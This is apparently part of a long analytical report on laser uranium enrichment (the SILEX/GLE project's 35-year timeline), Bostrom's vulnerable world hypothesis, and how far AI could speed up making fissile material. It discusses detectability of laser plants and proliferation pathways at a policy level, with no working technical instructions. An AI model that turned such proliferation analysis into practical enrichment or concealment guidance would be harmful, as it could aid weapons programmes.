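The critics had also assumed that success was near. Kemp expected the licence to be a watershed, but it was hardly one, because nobody used it. His advice that the NRC wait while somebody studied the risks has held up much better, since a five-year study would not have delayed the plant.

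*Don't Dive Headfirst into Laser Isotope Separation*, a 2009 warning from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cited unnamed experts' estimate that scientists could use lasers to make enough uranium for a weapon in a year or two. That estimate left out the time needed to develop the process. According to Silex's presentation, GLE needed about $600 million and 20 years to reach pilot scale. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts probably had in mind scientists who already had working equipment, and a weapons programme doesn't need a profitable process. But readers who took "1 or 2 years" as the whole lead time would have been badly misled.

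The critics were right about who would gain economically. Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment* records that Cameco agreed in September 2026 to buy everything the Paducah plant produces. Mercer reports that Cameco will pay its own average selling price, less the cost of selling. Silex estimates that it could recover uranium from the tails for less than $30 a pound, when the long-term price is about $94. If that estimate is right, nearly all the saving will go to GLE and its owners rather than to electricity customers, as Acton predicted. Security of supply, which Slakey and Cohen had left out, has since become the main argument for the plant. The NRC's draft gives the shortage of domestic enrichment as the reason for licensing the plant.

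USEC and General Electric disagreed over whether SILEX would be profitable. That question is still open, but so far USEC's doubts look better founded. General Electric has left the project, and the US Department of Energy has awarded GLE at most $28.5 million, while it has given billions of dollars to three other enrichment projects.

### Where thirty-five years went

Silex dates the invention only to "the 1990s". If research began around 1995 and GLE meets its 2030 target, production will have taken about 35 years to reach. The table divides that time by the main obstacle at each stage.

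| Years | What happened | Main use of the time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1995–2003 | Silex develops the process in Sydney; USEC backs it, then withdraws | Research | 8 years |
| 2003–2006 | Silex has no American partner until General Electric acquires the rights | Waiting for a market | 3 years |
| 2006–2009 | General Electric and its partners prepare the process for testing in North Carolina | Research | 3 years |
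| 2009–2012 | GLE tests the process while the NRC reviews its first application | Testing | 3 years |
| 2012–2021 | GLE leaves its plant unbuilt, finds a use for the Paducah tails and changes owners | Waiting for a market | 9 years |
| 2021–2027 | GLE reaches pilot scale and works on full-size equipment; the NRC reviews its second application | Testing | 6 years |
| 2027–2030 | GLE plans to build the plant | Construction | 3 years |

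Waiting for a market accounts for 12 years, research for 11, testing for 9 and construction for 3. Licensing adds nothing to the total because GLE had testing to do throughout both reviews, and the NRC finished each one before the company was ready to build. The two reviews together took about four and a half years.

The least certain entry is the wait for a market from 2012 to 2021, because GLE kept its test equipment running and would have needed some of what it learned in those years anyway. If half of that period counts as testing, the total wait for a market falls to seven and a half years and testing rises to thirteen and a half.

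Faster research would help most with the 11 years spent finding and developing the process. If AI had done all of that work instantly, the project would still have taken 24 years. If better modelling had also halved the testing time, by letting engineers build fewer versions of each machine, the project would have taken between 19 and 20 years.

Testing is harder to speed up than research because much of it consists of running equipment for months to see what fails, then waiting for manufacturers to make new parts. Construction depends on clearing land, pouring concrete and waiting for deliveries. GLE expects to need about 1,000 temporary workers at Paducah, and most of that work would remain even with a better process.

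Laser research could not have raised the price of uranium in 2013, but a much cheaper process might have been profitable even at that low price, and USEC might not have abandoned it in 2003. So the 12-year wait for a market partly reflects how good the process was. If an AI system had only reached the same design sooner, the market would have been just as poor, but a far better design might have avoided much of the wait.

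### A state that doesn't need a profit

A government that wants a bomb would not have to wait for a higher uranium price, a licence or a commercial plant, so the relevant milestone may be the pilot plant of 2025 rather than the factory planned for 2030. The Commonwealth of Kentucky describes the pilot plant as enriching "significant quantities" of uranium but does not say to what level, and nothing public shows that it could produce HEU.

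Of the 30 years from 1995 to the 2025 demonstration, 11 were research, 7 were testing and 12 were waiting. A state that had to repeat all the work at GLE's pace would therefore need about 18 years for research and testing, or about 7 if it somehow started with the finished research. Both figures are too low if GLE made important progress during the years counted here as waiting.

GLE's pace may be a poor guide to how quickly a government could develop the technology, because the company has never been a large effort. It has spent $600 million over 20 years, or about $30 million a year, and has about 120 employees and contractors. A determined government could spend several times as much. But the American government outspent GLE on its own laser programme, which never produced a plant, so extra money doesn't guarantee a quick result. Most of the states people worry about would also have fewer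 experienced engineers than GLE and less access to suppliers.

A later programme would have one advantage over Silex, because its leaders would know that the method can work. The 2025 demonstration is better evidence of this than either licence, because the NRC did not assess commercial viability in 2012 and left technical readiness out of its environmental review in 2026.

Even seven years is slow compared with Kemp's average of two years for a home-grown basic centrifuge. Either way, the country would still have to build and run a plant. A government in a hurry would therefore do better with centrifuges, and lasers would make sense mainly if it expected them to be much harder to detect. Outsiders took a median of about six years to discover the secret programmes of 1991 to 2009, so they would probably discover a seven-year laser project before it finished unless it was harder to detect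 than those programmes.

### What the newer assessments add

CSIS and NTI both published assessments of laser enrichment after the 2025 demonstration, and both think it would be harder to detect than centrifuge enrichment. CSIS's main reason is that inspectors have learned to recognise centrifuge plants by their typical layout, power demand and parts, and a laser plant would lack many of these signs. CSIS wants the IAEA to develop environmental sampling methods for laser plants, which suggests that inspectors can't yet rely on the distinctive traces the NRC said it expected in 2013.

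Both also expect a laser plant to be much smaller. NTI cites a 2016 study which estimated that a plant able to make about 30 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb, could be smaller than a basketball court. NTI compares this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. A fairer comparison is with Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant, which would not be much bigger than a basketball court. The 2016 study partly answers Acton's question of how small a useful laser plant could be, but it is an outside estimate of a classified process.

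The company's own claims are not much better supported. CSIS notes that independent evidence for the lower energy use is limited. In the NRC's draft, GLE's projection of a smaller physical footprint compares the technology with two earlier laser methods, not with centrifuges. Silex's website does claim a smaller environmental footprint than that of centrifuge plants.

CSIS and NTI worry that buying parts for laser enrichment would not give a buyer away, because lasers and precision optics have many ordinary uses in research, industry and medicine, while export controls tightly cover the special materials for centrifuges. In 2012 Robert Shaw expected custom-made parts to stand out, and GLE's behaviour gives him some support. GLE has set up its own classified factory in North Carolina and plans to make critical components in the United States, which it would have little reason to do if it could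 buy them ready-made. However, a commercial plant has to be more reliable than a secret one, so a weapons programme might make do with less specialised equipment. Even so, NTI thinks that obtaining powerful enough lasers would remain a serious obstacle for many states.

SILEX also has to start from uranium hexafluoride, as centrifuge plants do. CSIS finds this reassuring because the IAEA already monitors the plants that make the compound. CSIS overstates the point when it says that every enrichment technology depends on uranium hexafluoride, since the abandoned American laser programme worked on uranium atoms instead. A country with no nuclear industry would have to build or buy a supply of the compound before it could use SILEX, and others might notice. This is much less of an obstacle for a country that already enriches uranium, which is the kind of country CSIS fears most.

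CSIS considers the method well beyond terrorist groups, which could neither handle the uranium compound nor run the lasers. It is more concerned about technologically capable states such as Iran. NTI agrees that a secret laser programme would be technically demanding and require highly specialised expertise, but believes the technology would lower the barrier for a motivated state. These conclusions are compatible because a lower barrier can still be far too high for anyone without an industrial base.

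In 2012 it seemed possible that SILEX would be too cumbersome to make weapon-grade uranium. The companies' plans now make that seem less likely. Silex tells investors that the process could eventually make fuel for advanced reactors enriched to about 20%, the threshold for HEU. This is a sales pitch and doesn't show that the process can do it, and GLE's licence stops at 8%. But a company that expected trouble above conventional reactor levels would be unlikely to plan such a product.

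NTI and CSIS both recommend tighter export controls on laser equipment. NTI also wants states to declare more of their laser work to the IAEA, and CSIS wants companies to share design information early and accept frequent inspections. If the United States opened the Paducah site to IAEA inspectors, the agency could gain the experience with laser plants that it lacked in 2012.

Neither CSIS nor NTI identifies a country that has started or revived laser enrichment because of GLE's progress. Both warn about what states could do, so the fear that an American success would attract imitators remains untested. Any evidence of imitation may take some time to emerge, since even South Korea's small laser experiments took four years to become public, and GLE announced its successful demonstration only in autumn 2025.

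## The "easy nukes" argument and its extension to AI, from 2019

SILEX took decades to develop, and its owners still have to build a factory before they can sell anything. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked what would have happened if physics had allowed a nuclear bomb that needed no factory. Other writers have since extended his answer to AI.

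### A bomb made of glass and metal

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because fissile material is difficult to make. To illustrate a black ball, he imagines a different 1933, the year the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In this version, Szilard realises that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to cause a nuclear explosion, which is not true in reality. He cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and some would work it out anyway. Even if President Roosevelt manages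 to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, dismissed physicists guess the reason, a few of them talk, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Governments then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people have hidden some, and broken glass lies everywhere. Even in the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

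Bostrom's thought experiment changes only one fact, the difficulty of getting the material, and nearly every defence against nuclear weapons stops working. Bostrom thinks controlling materials and equipment is a great way to deal with some grey-ball threats, but it fails if the ingredients are already everywhere. The thought experiment explains why the material bottleneck matters so much, but it is not evidence that the bottleneck could disappear.

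### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve global problems when their own security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

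He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

Easy nukes are Nick Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" would probably devastate civilisation with it. These are people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He thinks more than one person in a million may belong to this group, which would be over 8,000 people today. They wouldn't need to cooperate, since a few hundred people who each destroyed a city would be enough.

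A more destructive attack can endanger civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom illustrates this with "moderately easy nukes", a world in which five semi-skilled people could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. He thinks this might not quite count as a civilisational vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, the world would be well past the threshold for such a vulnerability.

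### How far the bottleneck would have to fall

The moderately easy case is a useful benchmark because it can be compared with real projects. The table uses figures from the history of the centrifuge. Its last row is only a rough guide because it combines two of Kemp's estimates, the staff of a small plant and the average time countries took to develop a basic machine.

| Project | People | Time | Person-years | Result |
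|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately easy nukes | 5, semi-skilled | 1 year | 5 | A finished bomb |
| Union Carbide's centrifuge team | Up to 15, at an experienced company | 15 months | Up to 19 | A group of working centrifuges |
| A small national programme | About 40, including engineers | 2 years | About 80 | A basic centrifuge |

Even on Kemp's optimistic figures, a national programme would need about sixteen times as much labour as Bostrom's team before enriching any uranium for a weapon. The programme would still have to build and run the plant and make the bomb.

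A sixteenfold improvement is conceivable, since the centrifuge cut electricity use by an even larger factor, but electricity is only one input. To reach Bostrom's case, an advance would have to save labour, replace engineers with semi-skilled people, and eliminate most of the specialised equipment at the same time. No enrichment advance so far, including SILEX, has come close to that.

The yardstick also sets a very high threshold for harm. Fifteen percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. The Hiroshima bomb, of about 15 kilotons, killed roughly 100,000, so reaching the threshold through deaths alone would take some 12,000 attacks on that scale. Far fewer would probably cause economic collapse. Bostrom accepts that moderately easy nukes would greatly increase the threat from a well-resourced terrorist group, such as al-Qaeda in 2001 or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult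 that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. A government deciding what risks to tolerate should worry long before the material becomes easy enough to make to meet the yardstick, since a much smaller drop in difficulty could be enough for a hostile state.

### Why Bostrom singles out laser enrichment

Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and disastrous, but he favours giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research. His first example is laser isotope separation. He argues that any method of making weapon-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint would erode important barriers to proliferation, and that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be poor compensation. He would prefer enrichment to become harder and more expensive.

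The general idea, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can be worthwhile even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order matters. If better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes arrive before better ways of enriching uranium, inspectors have a chance to prepare. Governments may also be better able to handle a dangerous technology if it arrives later.

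This is a sound reason to want delay, but Bostrom adds no new evidence about lasers. He cites Kemp's writing from 2012, the year of the "watershed" warning, and doesn't estimate how small a laser plant could be. SILEX also wouldn't bring the world anywhere near his thought experiment. The ordinary case for discouraging laser enrichment, which Acton had made ten years earlier, is that it might help a few more states get the bomb, and that case is equally strong whether or not the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

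Bostrom addresses his advice to people who care about the long term, including researchers, funders and regulators. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, thinks altruism will not be enough. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he points out that markets supply too little safety, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. Acton had seen the same problem in companies that commercialise sensitive nuclear technology.

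The principle is harder to apply to AI. A physicist can decline to work on laser enrichment, but an AI developer can't easily make a system excellent at optics, chemistry and engineering without also making it useful for separating isotopes. Training it to refuse certain requests would restrict some users without removing the ability. Bostrom advises thinking twice about "enabling technologies" that would lead directly to dangerous ones, and gives machines that synthesise DNA as an example. General-purpose AI has far more uses than those machines, both protective and harmful, so it's much less clear whether slowing it would prevent more harm than protection it would hold back.

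### Whether there is a black ball at all

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) noted that many people in technology believed small groups could do ever more damage, with guns, germs, hacking and so on, but said he had never seen a data series that showed such a trend. He also quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one.

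Hanson also objects to Bostrom's remedy, which is much stronger policing and world governance. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, but he says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that Bostrom should look for new dangers of governance as well as new benefits. He fears that reasoning from extreme cases will produce bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". More government could prevent one unlikely catastrophe but cause another, such as a permanent tyranny, and nobody knows how to compare the two.

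That second objection is a good one. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence, because a black ball could appear without one. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of the power of bombs up to 1944. Enrichment does show something like a trend, since the smallest useful plant became much smaller. But states did not start weapons projects any more often, which supports Hanson's suspicion that easier access to a weapon doesn't translate directly into more harm.

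Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that could cause a catastrophe and that governments could hardly control. The opposing view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He thinks most scientists assume this view without arguing for it, as he once did.

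Nielsen argues that dangerous inventions seldom happen by accident, so the fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy bomb gives little support to the friendly view. There are so many ways to arrange matter that people have tried almost none of them by chance, but people who understand the physics can go straight to the promising ones. Nuclear weapons would have seemed absurd to anybody who didn't know the relevant science.

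His reply works well against accidental discovery, but governments and companies have deliberately searched for better enrichment methods for more than eighty years, and only two have ever operated commercially. This is decent evidence that there is no very easy method that ordinary human effort could find. It is weaker evidence about what a far larger or more capable search, such as one AI might make possible, would find.

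Nielsen also worries that an expert who merely says something is easy may prompt others to work out a way to do it. He recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb could be very simple, but refused to explain how. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Critics of SILEX similarly feared that its success would prompt others to try. The physicist's design did not give anyone a bomb, and Nielsen considers it fortunate that fissile material has remained hard to make and under control.

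### A century of research in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the best-developed case that AI could speed up discovery in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

They start from the historical pattern that ten times as much research doesn't bring ten times as much progress, because some work is duplicated and new ideas get harder to find. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that time, and they think AI could increase it far more. Even in their conservative scenario, where developers can't train larger models for lack of power, AI's total research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in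 a decade.

Research also needs laboratories, test equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by modelling research effort as thinking raised to the power of 0.7, multiplied by physical resources raised to the power of 0.3. If physical resources stay fixed, a tenfold increase in research effort requires about 27 times as much thinking. Because they expect thinking to grow by many orders of magnitude, they conclude that shortages of equipment would slow progress but not prevent the acceleration.

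The formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for too few experiments, which is doubtful for enrichment. Even with instant research, SILEX would have taken about 24 years, partly because of testing. Better analysis can reduce the number of tests, but it can't predict with certainty how a new machine will behave after six months of operation. If some of the testing has no substitute, extra thinking eventually stops helping.

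MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that their forecast concerns the average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance so quickly that the century of progress arrives even if other fields lag. They also expect AI to design much better experiments and to learn more from old data. But the average is a poor guide to any one field, and they expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive. Their argument gives reason to think a new idea for enrichment is more likely, but it doesn't show that anyone could soon build a plant based on it.

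Their list of dangerous technologies includes biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones and "huge arsenals of nuclear weapons". They don't mention cheap fissile material. The nuclear danger they describe comes from an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots, and the world economy becomes so large that states could afford a thousand times as many warheads. A government in that world could have robots build enrichment plants of the existing kind and wouldn't need a new way to enrich uranium. The labour and construction that make plants expensive today would cost very little.

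### Whether enrichment has an irreducible cost

Felix Choussat's essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about nuclear weapons, though its conclusions about almost everything else are alarming. Choussat sorts weapons by the obstacle to making them. For biological, chemical and cyber weapons, that obstacle is mostly expertise, which AI could supply. A nuclear programme that got all its expert advice for free would still face "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment and large-scale industrial manufacturing".

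*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) states that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time that dangerous projects need. But its examples are persuasion, early signs of AI help with pathogens, and convincing fake videos, none of which requires anything like an enrichment plant. As of November 2025, according to the paper, AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of society.

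Choussat is right that advice alone doesn't enrich uranium, but "irreducible" is too strong, because physical costs can fall. The centrifuge cut the electricity needed for the same amount of enrichment about fiftyfold, and engineers achieved this by learning how to build a different machine. The cost of a plant depends on what people know as well as on what they can buy, so a discovery can lower it.

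Nielsen's figures suggest that the energy in a nuclear weapon doesn't set a high minimum on its cost. He calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices. The American B83, a bomb of up to 1.2 megatons, cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its development. This argument is indirect, since the explosion's energy comes from the atomic nuclei and not from the plant that made the material. The B83 also came from a country that had already paid for its nuclear industry. A better comparison is a newcomer's first bomb, and by Nielsen's figures the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Still, he is right that bombs are expensive because the process is difficult, not because of the energy they contain.

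AI cannot remove some of the physical requirements for making nuclear weapons material. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes more than 120 kilograms of natural uranium, whatever the process. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel will always require shielding. These requirements rule out a bomb made of glass and a battery, but not a plant much cheaper than today's, and nobody knows how cheap such a plant could become.

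Choussat's essay has a similar tension between its claim about irreducible costs and its suggestion that a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people in every field, might make antimatter bombs practical. An AI that could do that could surely improve an enrichment plant. The claim about costs makes more sense if it applies only to the nearer prospect of AI as an expert assistant, which the surrounding passage is about. In the summary of a later post, Choussat calls the vulnerable world hypothesis "likely correct" and expects AI applied to basic science to reveal many ways of making cheap and extremely destructive weapons.

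### Many armed actors, or one dominant one

People who warn about AI and weapons often have two dangers in mind. Weapons that are easy to make might spread to many actors, as in the easy-nukes story, or a single actor with much better AI might gain a decisive advantage. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, refers to both when he argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers raw power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies. Shaw, Williams and colleagues at NTI (2025) separate them, listing new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces under one heading and proliferation and terrorism under another.

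Cheaper fissile material matters mainly to the spread of weapons, while dominance over a nuclear-armed rival depends on being able to destroy or block its weapons before it can use them. A rival has what nuclear strategists call a second-strike capability if its force could survive an attack and still retaliate. Bostrom's paper also covers the danger of losing that capability, as a Type-2a vulnerability that he calls "safe first strike". He imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track, so that whichever side attacks first escapes largely unharmed. This could happen without any change in the number of nuclear-armed states.

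Recent work on AI and dominance has the same focus. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leading power to neutralise its rivals through new weapons, defences against nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that disable retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists three ways AI could undermine deterrence, none of which is cheaper enrichment: autonomous weapons, intelligence that locates missiles and submarines, and military decisions that make a major war more likely.

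Analysts disagree about how near such dominance might be. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a fully successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because an attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy every silo in time. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI would give only limited dominance as long as rivals kept a secure second strike. Choussat is less confident, arguing in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that nuclear weapons would only give a state with much weaker AI some time, which it would have to use to make its forces harder to destroy.

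### What cheaper material would add

The United States and Russia already have more than enough material, and another thousand warheads would not help either country find the other's submarines. Extra warheads could help an attacker against missile silos, whose locations are known, but only if it also built the missiles to carry them. Material would become a limit only if arsenals grew far beyond any in history, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario. Current world stocks could not supply a thousand times today's number of warheads.

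Cheaper material would work against dominance if it led China, India and Pakistan, whose stocks are smaller, to build larger forces that were harder to destroy in a first strike. Horowitz (2026) suggests a further benefit, because nuclear-armed states that trust their second-strike capability appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. But a rival might see the larger force as preparation for an attack and build more weapons in response. A secure second-strike capability requires submarines, mobile launchers and reliable communications as well as warheads.

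An actor with excellent AI but no nuclear weapons might be a rich state or even a company. A first bomb would not let it dominate the nine states that already have arsenals, and several of them could destroy it in return. Until it had a force that could survive an attack, a known bomb programme might invite one, as happened with the reactors in Iraq and Syria. If such an actor did become dominant, this would more likely be because its AI had found a way to disable other countries' weapons, and then it might hardly need its own.

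A weak state has more modest aims, and cheaper material could do more to help it achieve them. A handful of bombs might deter an invasion or intimidate a neighbour, even if the state could deliver them only over short distances. Each new nuclear state also increases the number of pairs of nuclear states that could come into conflict. Nine states form 36 pairs, and fifteen would form 105. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but the new nuclear states would probably include some with dangerous neighbours, since those have the strongest reasons to arm.

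A terrorist group would need only to get one device to a city, which doesn't require a missile or a second-strike force, and threats of retaliation might not deter it. Bostrom therefore treats individuals and small groups as the main danger once a weapon becomes easy to make. But they could realistically make the material only in a world close to his case of five people working for a year.

The two dangers call for remedies that partly conflict. Choussat wants to stop the most capable AI from spreading, because anyone who had it could design weapons. But limiting it to a few holders would make it easier for one of them to dominate the rest. Governments face less of a dilemma over nuclear weapons, as long as making fissile material still requires uranium and a plant, because they can monitor and control both without first deciding who should have the best AI.

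## What AI can and cannot speed up in making fissile material, 2023 to 2026

To make fissile material, a state has to work out the theory and simulate it, run experiments, manufacture parts, build and operate a plant, and organise the people who do all this. AI helps with some of these tasks much more than with others, which limits how much time it can save overall.

If theory takes up a quarter of a programme's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole programme becomes only 22.5% shorter. To halve its length, AI would also have to make everything else more than one and a half times as fast. These proportions are illustrative, but SILEX's were similar, with research taking up about 11 of its 35 years. AI could save more time than this calculation shows, because a good enough idea can make a machine simpler to build or a round of tests unnecessary.

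### Theory and simulation

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and mathematical physics, so AI now produces original theory, and the old objection that it only repeats what humans have written no longer holds. An AI system might therefore propose a way to enrich uranium that nobody has published. In eighty years of searching, human researchers have found only two methods that ever operated commercially, but that record is now a weaker guide to what remains to be found.

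An idea for a physical process is much harder to check than a proof. A computer can verify a formal proof completely by checking each line, but it can test a machine's design only against a model of the machine, which may leave out whatever would make the real one fail.

AI has also done less well on open-ended scientific problems than on well-defined ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes expert tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the AI company released in September, could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The model rarely produced novel ideas and kept returning to the same design. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others proved to be guesses. AI might do better in physics, which has more exact laws than biology. Still, a system that can prove theorems may be poor at judging which of its practical ideas will work.

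A shortage of data used to be another strong reason to doubt that AI could help much. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) argue that an AI model is only as good as the data it learns from, and that most would-be weapon builders cannot get good data because it is scarce, proprietary or classified. Most of the nuclear experts they surveyed agreed that AI could help with simulation, but only if it had good data.

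This argument is stronger against AI that learns a task from examples than against AI that can reason from the laws of physics, because those laws are in any textbook. Bajema and Zarka themselves wrote that AI's role in weapons development could expand dramatically if the most advanced models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. The mathematical results of 2026 are a step in that direction, although proving theorems is still some way from mastering how real materials behave.

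A nuclear weapon that needs no fissile material at all remains speculative, and nobody has demonstrated one.

### Experiments

Faster theoretical work can produce more ideas than laboratories have time to test. Testing then limits progress, so the programme as a whole speeds up much less than its theoretical work does. Many ideas also fail when tested. Bajema and Zarka point out that designs that work in a simulation often go wrong in practice, because real equipment and surroundings vary in ways the simulation left out.

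A weapons programme might suffer less from a backlog of untested ideas than a university laboratory would, because it needs only one method that works. A long list of candidates would help it only if AI could pick out the few worth building. The evidence on this is mixed. Some of Anthropic's science staff found that Mythos 5.1 helped them sort good options from bad, but the company still counts poor strategic judgement among the model's main weaknesses.

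Automated laboratories could shorten the queue, and they are most advanced in biology. According to Bajema and Zarka, automated equipment and laboratories that scientists can use remotely have lowered some barriers there. Automated chemistry lags because reactions need complicated conditions and careful handling. Automation has also created a need for new practical skills rather than removing the need for skill. Bajema and Zarka expect nuclear work to benefit less from this commercial progress because the nuclear sector is less commercial, slower and more tightly regulated.

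An automated laboratory saves time mainly by running many small experiments side by side, so how much it helps depends on the type of experiment. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine will last six months can test ten at once, but still has to wait six months for the answer.

### Manufacturing, construction and operation

In *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) made an early attempt to find out what AI could do for the production of nuclear material in particular. They looked at how civilian industries were using AI and asked which uses might carry over. Companies were already using it to detect faults in machinery and to fine-tune designs and production lines. He and Degtyarev thought the automated discovery of new methods had the most potential, but it was still at an early stage in nuclear science. They concluded that AI could make production cheaper, safer and more efficient,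 and worried that this would also help secret weapons programmes.

The article's survey can show that a technique might be transferable, but not how much difference it would make. An AI tool that cuts a factory's costs by 5% would look the same in the survey as one that halves them. The article's subtitle describes AI as "revolutionizing" nuclear material, which goes well beyond this evidence.

The experts in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected 3D printing and robots to improve manufacturing gradually, but doubted that these would help much with the most specialised parts. The study's main text concludes that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. The appendix is less reassuring. It says that AI combined with robots and 3D printing could shorten timelines, reduce the space needed for production and help to overcome a lack of tacit knowledge.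 Both could be right, because the main text describes AI as it was in 2025 and the appendix describes what might happen over the following five to ten years.

Construction gets less attention. Bajema and Zarka divide weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, with no separate stage for building the plant. AI can help draw up plans and schedules, but most of the physical work would remain, as it would for the planned SILEX plant. Capable robots could eventually do much of this work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's "industrial explosion" depends on them. A small military plant would need far less building than a commercial one, so slow construction would delay it less.

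AI already helps to run nuclear facilities. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) drew on a workshop of 23 experts to examine the security of these facilities and their suppliers. They think humans must keep authority over decisions where a mistake could be very serious, partly because it can be hard to tell why an AI model gave a particular answer. A secret weapons programme would not have to explain a model's answers to a safety regulator, but bad advice could still wreck its equipment.

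AI is likely to help experienced operators more than beginners. A fault-detection system has to be trained on records of normal operation, and only someone who already runs a plant has those records. Beginners have the most trouble earlier, before their plant operates normally.

### Organisation

Bad management delayed or ruined many of the weapons programmes that Hymans studied, and Bajema and Zarka expect it to hold back the use of AI as well. AI experts and nuclear engineers have different training and habits and rarely work in the same team. Bureaucracies also resist change, and their departments may not share what they know.

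Anthropic's experience suggests that large productivity gains for individual workers may not speed up a whole organisation by as much. In February 2026 the company surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model. Their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity, according to the system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each new model. The staff also said that the model had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks and understanding the organisation's priorities. Seven months later, with a more capable model, the company still saw no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. The staff may have overestimated their gains, but faster individual work could also produce this gap if it leads to delays elsewhere. The gap appeared even though AI research is mostly done on computers, where AI ought to help most.

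AI may help a government more if it cannot recruit enough specialists. Anthropic had five teams, each a biologist paired with an expert in using AI, spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

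The exercise had just five teams, and they only had to write a plan. The model's mistakes were also more likely to go uncorrected when its user didn't know enough to challenge it. Even so, the exercise is some evidence that AI could make up for a lack of specialists, which was Yugoslavia's problem under Tito.

### Where the expert studies agree and differ

Bajema and Zarka's year-long study, sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, combined a review of published work with interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Each of the main nuclear questions was answered by between 20 and 42 people, most of them from the United States and its allies. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it mostly helps those who already have skills and money.

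This is informed opinion, since there are hardly any cases in which anyone could measure AI's effect on a weapons programme. Nuclear experts also have a particular reason to underestimate AI, because, as Bajema and Zarka warn, people used to the slow pace of nuclear technology can become complacent about one that changes much faster. Their respondents answered before the AI discoveries of 2026, so their views on theory are more out of date than their views on materials and equipment.

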